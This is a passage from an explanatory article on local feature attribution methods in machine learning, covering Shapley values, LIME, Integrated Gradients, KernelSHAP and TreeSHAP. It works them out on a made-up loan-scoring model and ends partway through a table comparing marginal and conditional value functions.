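# Local feature attribution: explaining a prediction with one number per input feature

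## Explaining a single prediction

Local feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. They give each input feature one number, its attribution value, which represents the feature's contribution to that prediction and can be positive or negative. These methods are part of explainable AI, the study of how to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a review of ways to compute such numbers, calls local feature attribution "extremely popular" among the many ways of explaining a model.

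A model here is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an output. Each item in the description is a feature, such as an applicant's income, a word in an email, or a pixel in a photograph. The output is often a score, like a probability or a number of risk points, and whoever runs the model compares it with a threshold to make a decision. A feature can change the score without changing the decision, so it is useful to distinguish the two.

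### A loan application with three features

The following made-up credit model is small enough that a reader can work out every method on it by hand. It has three features, each 0 or 1: A is low income, B is a recent missed payment and C is a short address history. The risk score is

score = 10 + 20A + 20B + 30AB + 6C

and the lender refuses anyone who scores 50 or more. The applicant in question has A = B = C = 1, scores 10 + 20 + 20 + 30 + 6 = 86, and gets a refusal. With three yes-or-no features there are only eight possible applicants:

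| Low income (A) | Missed payment (B) | Short address history (C) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | loan |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 16 | loan |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | loan |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 | loan |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 36 | loan |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 36 | loan |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 80 | refusal |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 86 | refusal |

Most of the formula is easy to interpret. For example, a short address history adds 6 points regardless of the applicant's other features. The term 30AB is harder because it adds 30 points only when low income and a missed payment occur together. Those points belong to neither feature alone, but an explanation with one number per feature must still assign them to individual features.

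The refusal could be explained in several ways. Feature attribution would give three numbers, one per feature. Under many methods, these would have to add up to 76 if the applicant is compared with one who has none of the three features and scores 10. A counterfactual is a version of the input, preferably with few or small changes, that receives a different decision. For example, the same applicant without the missed payment would score 36 and get the loan. An anchor is a rule about some of the features such that, when it holds, the model gives the same decision with high probability. Here, "low income and a recent missed payment" is an anchor because it leads to refusal whatever the address history.

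### One prediction or the whole model

All of these explanations are local, meaning that each concerns one input. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all inputs, or on average over a dataset. The loan model's formula is a complete global explanation. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) illustrates the general point with linear models, whose coefficients describe the relation between features and prediction for every input. A complex model has no such compact summary, but its behaviour on a single input is easier to describe.

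Local explanations are simpler, but *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) observes that they can be faithful to the model near one input and wrong about it elsewhere. It adds that features important globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with a toy problem in which one class of points forms a right-angled triangle in the plane. Over the whole dataset, the horizontal and vertical coordinates are equally important for classification. Both matter near the hypotenuse, but along each of the other two sides the classification depends almost entirely on one of them.

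Researchers also use local explanations to explain a model as a whole. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin choose a small set of representative predictions and explain each one, so that someone deciding whether to deploy a model can look at a sample of its behaviour as well as its accuracy.

### What an explanation made after training is for

People use attribution when they want to know why an existing complex model produced a given output. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of the online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, calls this post-hoc interpretability, as opposed to interpretability by design, where the builder chooses a model simple enough to read. Another chapter, *Goals of Interpretability*, gives three reasons to want interpretability: to improve the model, to justify the model or its predictions to others, and to learn something about the subject matter.

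Different people need different things from an explanation. A developer may be looking for mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues recall a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome the model was supposed to predict. This would be hard to spot from the raw data and the predictions, but easy to spot in an explanation that listed the ID among the reasons for a prediction. A doctor using an image classifier needs to decide whether to believe a particular recommendation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest that showing the doctor which part of the image led to the recommendation could help the doctor compensate for the model's weaknesses.

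*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) distinguishes three purposes an explanation might serve for someone like the refused applicant: helping them understand why the decision was made, giving them grounds to contest it, and showing them what they could change to get a different result next time. European law has since taken up the first two of these purposes. In February 2025, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile telephone operator had turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer is entitled to an explanation that makes it possible to understand and challenge the decision.

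Some researchers reject after-the-fact explanations for uses of this kind. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that such explanations are often unreliable and can mislead, and that inherently interpretable models avoid the problem because they supply their own explanations, which are faithful to what the models compute. The objection is right for the loan example, because anyone who can see the formula needs no approximation of it. It is weaker for text and images. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) points out that almost no interpretable rule-based system is suitable for them, because the number of possible features is so large.

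### Senses of "importance"

People call a feature important for several different reasons, and the reasons can rank the same features differently.

Each attribution value is one feature's signed contribution to a single prediction. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives the example of a Titanic passenger. The survival rate among all passengers was 32%, and the model predicts a 67% chance for this passenger. Being female accounts for the increase. Travelling third class lowers her predicted chance, and being an adult lowers it slightly.

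A list of "most important features" may show only the magnitude of each contribution, without its sign. Such a list would correctly rank third class above adulthood, but a reader could not tell from it that both lowered the passenger's predicted chances.

A feature's sensitivity is how much the output would change if the feature moved slightly from its current value. Baehrens and colleagues define their explanations this way, as the gradient of the predicted probability, which gives the rate at which the probability rises or falls as each feature increases. A feature can have a large contribution and zero sensitivity. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. The difference in output between x = 0 and x = 2 is due entirely to x, because x is the only input, yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero.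 The two measures can differ because a contribution always compares the input with some other input (the reference), whereas a gradient depends only on how the function behaves very close to the input.

When the decision depends on a score threshold, it also matters whether sensitivity refers to the score or the decision. Removing the applicant's short address history lowers the score from 86 to 80, but the lender still refuses.

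The last common meaning of importance is average influence over a dataset. Random forests, a 2001 method that combines many decision trees, already included a measure of this kind. It can rank features differently from the local measures. Suppose that one loan applicant in a hundred has a recent missed payment and that half of all applicants have a short address history. Erasing every missed payment from the records would lower the average score by at most half a point, because it would take at most 50 points off one applicant in a hundred. Erasing every short address history would lower the average by 3 points, so address history is the more important feature on this measure. For the refused applicant the order is reversed, because removing the missed payment takes 50 points off the score and removing the short address history takes off only 6.

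Averaging can also hide a feature whose effects cancel out. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to separate *Iris versicolor* from *Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica*. Their local explanations show that *setosa* is distinguished from *versicolor* by a smaller petal area, and *virginica* by a larger one. Petal size matters for both, but in opposite directions, so an average of the signed effects could make it look minor. Global rankings also have no agreed definition of importance. *Methods Overview* lists several rankings and remarks that "importance is defined differently by each of the methods".

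### From masking one feature to SHAP

Early methods for explaining a prediction by each feature's contribution worked only for particular types of model. The Titanic example uses a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent within each class. Taking the logarithm of its formula therefore turns the prediction into a sum with one term per feature.

In 2008 Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published a method that works for any classifier, and Lemaire and colleagues published a similar one in the same year. As Štrumbelj and Kononenko describe it, the idea was to ignore one feature at a time and record how far the prediction moved from its original value. They illustrate the problem with this approach using the expression "1 OR 1", which is 1 if either value is 1. Hiding either value alone leaves the result at 1, so the method gives both values zero importance even though the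 result depends on them.

Štrumbelj, Kononenko and a colleague responded in 2009 by considering every possible subset of features, which fixes the problem, but the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Their 2010 paper made the approach practical by sampling and proved that the resulting contributions are Shapley values, which game theorists had used since 1953 to divide a joint gain among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added to the others, taken over every order of adding them. For "1 OR 1", the two values now get 1/8 each. These add up to 1/4, the difference between certainty of a 1 when both values are known and the 3/4 chance of a 1 when both are hidden.

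The methods most widely used today came some years later. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs near one input and reports its coefficients. Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues, 2017) adds up the gradient along a path from the reference to the input, so it picks up changes that the gradient at the input misses. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing methods, including LIME and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method, all explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects. They argued that Shapley values give the only such sum with certain desirable properties, and gave the name SHAP to a family of methods and a software tool based on these values.

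The main alternatives date from almost the same time. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals in 2017. In their example, which is close to the one here, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Anchors followed in 2018. There are now dozens of methods for producing attribution values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey them in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions about what a contribution is.

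### The appeal of one number per feature

A reader can sort a list with one number per feature, shorten it to the first few entries, and draw it as a bar chart with the features that raise the score on one side and those that lower it on the other. Ribeiro and colleagues chose this format partly because they thought lay readers would be more comfortable with a few weighted features than with, say, a network of probabilities. They added that the list has to stay small because nobody can take in hundreds of contributions, even if each one can be inspected. For text, LIME therefore limits the number of words it reports.

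A bar chart of a few feature attributions can show that a classifier's accuracy figure shouldn't be trusted. "Why Should I Trust You?" gives the example of a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, which was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. The chart for one post showed that the prediction rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no bearing on religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

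The format also works across different types of model. Štrumbelj and Kononenko imagine a user who replaces a classifier with a better one of a different type. The user would have to learn to read a new kind of explanation if the explanation method worked only for the old type. A general method keeps the explanation in the same form and lets the user compare the two models' contributions side by side.

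Two years after introducing LIME, its inventors objected in the anchors paper that a reader cannot tell which other inputs its weights apply to, though they granted that the weights convey relative importance in an easily understood way. In one of their examples, LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in a film review that a model has classed as favourable. Someone who applied that weight to another review could be misled, because "not" makes a review more favourable in "not bad" and less favourable in "not good". In the loan model, the effect of low income also depends on the other inputs, although its sign stays the same. Low income adds 20 points for an applicant with a clean payment record and 50 for one who has recently missed a payment.

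## How the number for each feature is calculated

To give low income a single number, an attribution method has to combine its two possible effects of 20 and 50 points. With the applicant who has A = B = C = 0 as the reference, there are 86 − 10 = 76 points to account for. (A different reference would give different numbers.)

### Shapley values

Imagine turning the reference applicant into the refused one by changing one feature at a time. If low income comes first, it raises the score from 10 to 30 and so adds 20. The missed payment then raises it from 30 to 80, adding 50, and the short address history adds the last 6. If the missed payment comes first instead, it adds 20 and low income adds 50. The model gives no reason to prefer one order, so the Shapley value averages over all six:

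| Order of change | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 50 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 50 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 50 | 20 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 50 | 20 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 50 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 50 | 20 | 6 |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 6 |

Every order starts at 10 and ends at 86, so each row sums to 76 and the averages do too.

The general definition needs a value function v, a rule giving the model's output when only some of the features are known. Here v(S) is the score when the features in the set S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have their reference values. Its eight possible values are the eight scores in the loan table. For a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

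φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds once the features in S are in place. The first bracket is a weight. As Sarpong and Commey explain, it equals the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, so the formula and the table of orders must agree. For low income there are four sets to consider:

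| Features already changed | Weight | Score before | Score after | A adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 1/6 | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| C | 1/6 | 16 | 36 | 20 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 36 | 86 | 50 |

The weighted sum is 20/3 + 50/6 + 20/6 + 50/3 = 35, as before.

Much of the literature uses terms from game theory. In *Shapley Values*, another chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the players are the feature values of one case, and the gain they share is the prediction for that case minus the average prediction. The loan calculation has the same form, but it subtracts the prediction for a single reference applicant instead of the average prediction.

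### The properties behind the formula

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing the total has all four of these properties for every possible value function:

- Completeness: the values add up to the prediction minus the reference output.
- Symmetry: two features get equal values if each adds the same amount as the other, whichever other features are already in place.
- Zero for a feature that never changes the output: if adding the feature makes no difference to any set of other features, its value is 0.
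- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two models, each feature's value for the whole is the sum of its values for the two parts.

In the loan score example, these properties allow only one set of numbers. Additivity lets us treat the terms 20A, 20B, 6C and 30AB separately. In the term 20A, the other two features never change the output and get 0, so completeness gives all 20 points to A. The terms 20B and 6C work the same way. In the term 30AB, C gets 0 and the other two features are symmetric, so they get 15 points each. Low income therefore gets 20 + 15 = 35. The general proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, follows the same steps, because any value function is a sum of terms that are each nonzero only when every feature in some group is present.

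Additivity is the hardest of the four to justify on grounds of fairness. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) defend it on practical grounds, since it lets one attribute separate processes individually and add the attributions to get the same answer as for the whole system, provided the processes' results add up. Nothing in the lender's formula requires the 30 joint points to be split in half. That split comes from symmetry, even though symmetry seems easier to justify than additivity.

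An equal split at least matches what most people would do. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed 34 online workers a small decision tree for the risk of a disease, in which the risk rose from an average of 20 to 80 for a patient with both a fever and a cough. They asked the workers to divide the 60-point increase between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, and smaller groups gave more to one symptom or the other. The study was small and tested only one very symmetrical case. It measured which division people find natural, but could not show that the division is correct because there is no independent fact to check it against.

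The same paper has a better argument for averaging over orders. In its first model, the risk is 80 with both fever and cough and 0 otherwise. In its second, a cough adds 10, so the risk is 90 with both symptoms and 10 with a cough alone. An older method for trees uses only the order in which the tree tests the features, and records how the average prediction changes at each step. Suppose patients are spread evenly over the four combinations of symptoms, and the prediction being explained is for a patient with both. The first tree tests fever first, so the average goes from 20 to 40 to 80, and cough gets 40. The second tree tests cough first, so the average goes from 25 to 50 to 90, and cough gets 25. Cough's value is lower in the second model even though its effect on the risk is larger. Averaging over both orders gives cough 30 in the first model and 35 in the second.

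Lundberg and Lee had made this requirement, which they called consistency, one of the defining properties of SHAP. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every situation, the feature's attribution value must not fall. They argued that only the Shapley value satisfies consistency, completeness and a rule that missing features get 0, so requiring symmetry as well was redundant. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample to this claim and proves that the result holds if symmetry is also required.

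Giving up completeness allows other choices. The Banzhaf value, for example, gives every set S the same weight. For the loan applicant it also produces 35, 35 and 6, since low income adds 20 to two of the four sets and 50 to the other two, an average of 35. If the lender added another 12 points for anyone with all three features, the Shapley value would give each feature 4 of those points. The Banzhaf value would give each feature only 3, because only one of the four sets contains both of the other features, and would leave 3 points unassigned.

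### LIME

LIME needs an input, a way to switch off its features, and access to the model's outputs. In text, switching off a feature means deleting a word. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues treat each patch of similar pixels as a feature and switch it off by turning it grey.

The method then makes a few thousand altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of features switched off, and runs the model on every copy. It weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. It usually selects a handful of features to keep, then fits a linear formula to the model's outputs by minimising the weighted squared error. The method returns the formula's coefficients. In the original experiments, with 5,000 copies, this took under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop and about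 ten minutes for a large image classifier.

The loan model has so few features that one can use all eight possible copies, once each. Suppose that switching off a feature divides a copy's weight by four. The refused applicant then has weight 1, the three copies with one feature switched off have weight 1/4, the next three have 1/16 and the reference applicant has 1/64. The best-fitting linear formula is

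score ≈ −9.2 + 44A + 44B + 6C

and LIME would report 44, 44 and 6. With a limit of two features, it would leave out the address history.

These coefficients are slopes of a fitted formula, so they need not sum to 76. Here they sum to 94. The formula gives 84.8 for the refused applicant, close to the true score of 86. For the same applicant without the missed payment it gives 40.8 (the true score is 36), and for the reference applicant it gives −9.2, which is 19.2 points too low. σ determines how much accuracy far from the refused applicant is given up for accuracy nearby. If all eight copies counted equally, the coefficients would be 35, 35 and 6. As the weight concentrates on the closest copies, the first two rise towards 50.

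Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too far from linear, even close to the input, for any such formula to fit well. They suggest measuring the error on the altered copies and showing it to the user. A second limitation comes from the choice of features and would not show up in the same way. They give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no list of patches can explain because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

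### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients needs an input, a reference, and a model whose gradient one can calculate, such as a neural network. It moves from the reference to the input in a straight line and keeps track of how steeply the output responds to each feature on the way. For feature i, with value xᵢ in the input and x′ᵢ in the reference, the attribution value is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

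This is the change in the feature multiplied by the average gradient along the line. Here, α is the fraction of the distance covered so far.

In the loan example, all three features go from 0 to 1 together, so A = B = C = α at every point on the line. The gradient of the score with respect to A is 20 + 30B, which equals 20 + 30α on the line. It rises steadily from 20 to 50, so its average is 35. The same calculation gives 35 for B, and the gradient for C is 6 throughout. Integrated Gradients therefore returns 35, 35 and 6, the same as the Shapley values. Most points on the line describe applicants who cannot exist, such as one with half a missed payment, but the formula still gives a score for them.

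For a real network, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations were enough. If the gradient is taken at the end of each step, 20 steps would give 35.75 for each of A and B, and 300 steps would give 35.05. Completeness lets a user check the error. The 20-step values sum to 77.5 when they should sum to 76, so more steps are needed.

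Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley values here because of another way to write the Shapley value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen found in 1972. In Owen's version, every other feature is present independently with probability t, and the average amount that feature i adds is then averaged over all t from 0 to 1. In the loan model, the missed payment is present with probability t, so low income adds 20 + 30t on average. Integrated Gradients averages the same expression, with α in place of t. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) uses Owen's version as a starting point for faster estimates.

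Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods agree for every input and reference if and only if the model is a sum of terms that are each either a product in which no feature appears more than once, such as 30AB, or a function of a single feature, linear or not. Most neural networks don't have this form.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the two methods produce different answers. The model's output is the smaller of two numbers, the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). On the straight line from the reference to the input, the second number is always three times the first, so the first determines the output and Integrated Gradients gives it the whole change of 1. The Shapley value changes one number at a time and averages over both orders. The first change has no effect because the other number is still 0, and the second raises the output by 1, so each number receives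 1/2. Both answers satisfy completeness. The paper calls it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one, which seems reasonable, since the first answer reflects which number limited the output along the line and the second reflects that the output would have stayed at 0 if either number had.

### The gradient and the leave-one-out change

The plain gradient is the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature at the given input, so it needs no reference. For the refused applicant, the slopes are 20 + 30 = 50 for low income, the same for the missed payment, and 6 for the short address history. For the reference applicant, they would be 20, 20 and 6.

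A slope is a rate, in points per unit of the feature. To turn it into a contribution, people often multiply it by the difference between the feature's value and its reference value. That works for small changes but can be very inaccurate for large ones. Sun and Sundararajan give the example of a firm whose spending on a foreign good is the amount bought, times the price, times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final point attributes 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate, for a total of 130.5. The Shapley values are about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which sum to 86.

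The leave-one-out change is how much the model's output falls when one feature is set to its reference value and the others are kept the same. Calculating it requires the input, the reference and the model's outputs. For the refused applicant, the changes are 50, 50 and 6. These equal the gradients only because the loan score is a straight-line function of each feature when the others are fixed.

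The three leave-one-out changes sum to 106, which is 30 too many. Removing either low income or the missed payment removes the 30 joint points, so the method counts them twice. In other models the sum can be too small, as with "1 OR 1", where both values get zero. The leave-one-out change is what a feature adds when it comes last, and the Shapley formula averages this with what the feature adds in every earlier position.

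| Method | What it calculates | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | average amount added, over all orders | 35 | 35 | 6 | 76 |
| Integrated Gradients | average slope on the line from the reference, times the change in the feature | 35 | 35 | 6 | 76 |
| LIME, with the weights above | slope of a linear formula fitted near the input | 44 | 44 | 6 | 94 |
| Gradient | slope at the input | 50 | 50 | 6 | 106 |
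| Leave-one-out change | fall in the score when the feature alone goes back to the reference | 50 | 50 | 6 | 106 |

Without the term 30AB, every row would read 20, 20 and 6. All the disagreement comes from the points that two features produce together.

### Contributions and the effects of changes

Suppose the refused applicant learns that the missed payment contributed 35 points and wants to know what would happen without it. The model gives the same applicant without the missed payment a score of 36, which is below the threshold of 50, so the lender would approve the loan. Subtracting the contribution from the original score gives 86 − 35 = 51, which wrongly implies another refusal.

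The missed payment's value of 35 is its correct share of the 76-point total, after the Shapley formula divides the 30 joint points equally between it and low income. But removing the missed payment lowers the score by 50, because it removes all 30 joint points, including the 15 credited to low income. In the explanation of the new score of 36, low income gets 20, the missed payment gets 0 and the short address history gets 6. The missed payment's value has fallen by 35, and low income's has fallen by 15 although the applicant's income is the same.

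A reader who wants the effect of a single change should therefore use the leave-one-out change or run the model on the altered input. But leave-one-out changes mislead when two or more features change. Subtracting 50 twice from 86 gives a predicted score of −14 for an applicant with neither low income nor a missed payment. The true score is 16, which is also the result of subtracting the two Shapley values from 86. The Shapley values give the right answer here because the change removes both features that share the joint points.

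*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) discusses the same error with a medical example. A plot of SHAP values against age rises between 43 and 53, and a doctor might conclude that the predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. This conclusion follows if the SHAP values of the other features stay the same as age varies, but if they also change, the prediction can move quite differently from the plot. In an additive model, where each feature has a separate effect, the SHAP values do not depend on one another, so the doctor's reading is correct. This reading is also roughly correct in any region where the other SHAP values barely change. In the loan model, the same reading is correct for the short address history, whose 6 points are both its contribution and the effect of removing it.

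Even the sign of a contribution doesn't show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the score. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model x₁ − x₂² and a person whose second feature is 4. If that feature is spread evenly between 2 and 8 in the population, its square averages 28. The person's own square is 16, so the second feature gets a Shapley value of 28 − 16 = +12. Yet increasing the feature would lower the person's score, since the slope at 4 is −8. The value is positive because this feature lowers the person's score by less than it lowers scores on average.

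### The cost of exact Shapley values

The Shapley formula uses the output for every subset of the features. Each of the d features is either in a subset or out of it, so there are 2^d subsets. A single prediction therefore requires 8 outputs for three features, about a million for twenty and about a billion for thirty. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features. Going through every order of the features would take far more work, because 20 features have more than two billion billion orders, though many of these pass through the same subsets.

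Štrumbelj and Kononenko's remedy was to draw orders at random and average what each feature adds. The estimate is right on average, but its random error shrinks slowly as more orders are drawn. In a random order, low income adds 20 or 50 points with equal probability, so the estimate from 100 orders has a standard error of 1.5 points, and cutting that to 0.15 would take 10,000 orders. Each order also takes one model run per feature. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a 100-by-100-pixel image would need 10,000 runs per order, which is one of their reasons for preferring Integrated Gradients.

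Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates all the values together. It works like LIME: it switches features off, runs the model and fits a weighted linear formula. The difference lies in the weights. LIME's inventors chose theirs by judgement, whereas Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. A subset S gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

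where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. Very small and very large subsets count most, since they show what a feature does almost alone or with almost all the others in place. With ten features, a subset of one or nine weighs 70 times as much as a subset of five. For the empty set and the full set the weight is infinite, which means that the fitted formula must match the model exactly at the reference and at the input. This guarantees completeness.

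With three features, the six remaining subsets each have a weight of 1/3. The three numbers must sum to 76, and adding the numbers for the features present to 10 must give scores as close as possible to the model's. The solution is 35, 35 and 6. The resulting formula gives the correct score for C alone and for A with B, but its scores for the other four subsets are 15 points too high. For example, it gives 51 for low income with a short address history, while the model gives 36. The mistaken subtraction above amounts to using this formula where it does not fit.

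In practice, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the 2^d subsets, because using all of them would save no computation. Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer runs of the model than separate sampling for each feature to reach a similar accuracy. Liu and colleagues describe it as slow, with estimates that vary a good deal between samples, and mention a later variant, LeverageSHAP, that chooses its subsets more efficiently.

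Computing exact values for a large model requires using the model's structure. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists several types of model for which researchers have done this, including linear models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks. The most widely used case is the tree ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Because the outputs are added, one can explain each tree separately and add the results. For a model with 100 features and 50 trees, each using two features that no other tree uses, this requires four outputs per tree, or 200 in all, compared with about 10^30 for the model as a whole.

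Real trees use more features than that, and TreeSHAP handles the subsets inside each tree. To find a tree's output for one subset, the algorithm starts at the top and follows the case's own branch wherever the tree tests a feature in the subset. Where the tree tests any other feature, the algorithm follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training cases went each way. Doing this for every subset takes time proportional to TL2^d, for d features and T trees with up to L leaves each. Lundberg and colleagues noticed that the algorithm can send all the subsets down the tree at once. At each branch, it records the proportion of subsets that would get there, separately for each subset size because the Shapley weights depend on size. This reduces the time to TLD², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. For trees of depth 10 and 100 features, a factor of 2^100 becomes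 100. In their test, explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 such trees took 0.08 seconds.

Later versions are even faster. One of them, Linear TreeShap, takes time proportional to LD for a single tree. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes the idea behind it, which is to multiply polynomials instead of going through all the subsets of each size. For example, when (1 + ay)(1 + by)(1 + cy) is multiplied out, the coefficient of y² is ab + ac + bc, the sum of the products of all pairs.

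*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) uses Owen's version of the formula, which takes the feature's expected effect when each other feature is present with probability t, and averages it over all values of t from 0 to 1. In the loan model the expected effect is 20 + 30t, a straight line, so its value at t = 1/2 gives the exact answer of 35. For a tree it is a more complicated curve, but they found that evaluating it at eight fixed values of t was enough to reach the limit of the computer's precision, even for very deep trees. On 12 test models, this method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the original TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. The new code has replaced the old in XGBoost, a popular library for building tree ensembles, with no change to the commands users call.

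## How the reference, the data and the method change the numbers

The values of 35, 35 and 6 come from comparing the refused applicant with someone who has none of the three features. Suppose we instead compare the applicant with someone who has only the low income, and so scores 30. Low income now gets 0 because both people have it, the missed payment gets 50, and the short address history still gets 6. These sum to 56, the difference between their scores of 86 and 30. The model, the applicant and the Shapley formula have not changed.

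A model needs a value for every feature before it can return an output, so an attribution method has to fill in something for the features it treats as unknown. There are three usual ways to do this:

- Fixed reference: the unknown features take their values from one chosen input.
- Marginal: the unknown features take the values of people drawn at random from the population, whatever the known features are, and v(S) is the average output.
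- Conditional: the unknown features take the values of people who match the applicant on the known features, and v(S) is again the average output.

The marginal value function is v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)] and the conditional one is v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where x is the input, X is a random member of the population and R is the set of features outside S. Many papers call the marginal function "interventional" and the conditional one "observational".

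### Choosing a single reference

A fixed reference is the simplest choice and needs only one run of the model to compute v(S) exactly, but choosing the reference is difficult. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* gives the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with an all-zero reference. A man's gender gets a value of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1 and the model's coefficients are changed to match, even though both versions of the model make the same prediction for him.

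Using the average of each feature as the reference removes this dependence on coding, but the reference person is then half male and half female, which matches nobody in the data. For images, a pixel that matches a fixed reference always gets 0. With a black reference, the black parts of an object therefore get no credit, even if the model relies on them.

Sarpong and Commey cite work in which changing the reference from all zeros to the mean could flip the sign of most features' Integrated Gradients values, for the same model and input. They explain this as the result of asking a different question with each reference, not as a fault in the method. In their view, the mistake is to leave the reference unstated or to present the values as the only correct ones. The loan example supports this view, since 0 and 35 are both correct values for low income.

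### Using a population as the reference

Suppose that each of the three features is present in half of all loan applicants, independently of the other two. The eight types of applicant are then equally common and their average score is 40.5, so the values must add up to 86 − 40.5 = 45.5 points.

A feature's marginal Shapley value is the average of its values over every fixed reference in the population. For low income, half of the references also have a low income and give a value of 0. A quarter have neither a low income nor a missed payment and give 35. The other quarter have a missed payment but not a low income and give 50. The average is 35/4 + 50/4 = 21.25. The missed payment gets 21.25 by the same calculation, and the short address history gets 3 because half of the references have one too.

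The reference population can also be a chosen group. If the refused applicant wants to know what separates them from people who got the loan, the references should be the six types of approved applicant. Their average score is 26.3, and the values become 28.3, 28.3 and 3.

For a linear model, the marginal value has a simple formula:

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient, xᵢ its value in the input and μᵢ its population mean. The short address history enters the loan score linearly, so its value is 6 × (1 − 0.5) = 3. An applicant with a long address history gets 6 × (0 − 0.5) = −3, although the lender's formula adds and subtracts nothing for them. They get a negative value because they avoid 6 points that half of the population incurs. If only one applicant in ten had a short address history, its value for the refused applicant would be 6 × 0.9 = 5.4.

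A characteristic therefore gets a larger attribution when it is rarer. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that this violates symmetry. In their example, the model adds two features that both equal 2 in the input. The model treats the features alike, yet they get different attributions if one equals 2 less often in the population. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the feature further from its mean does more to explain why the output departs from the average. The reply seems right, because these attributions are meant to explain a departure from the average.

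### A feature the model does not use

When features are independent, knowing one gives no information about the others, so the marginal and conditional values are the same. They differ when features are correlated, and Janzing and colleagues give an extreme example.

A model outputs the value of feature B, which is 1 for half of the population and 0 for the rest. The data also contain D, an exact copy of B that the model ignores. The average prediction is 0.5. The applicant has B = D = 1, so the model predicts 1.

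| Features known | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.5 | 1 |
| B and D | 1 | 1 |

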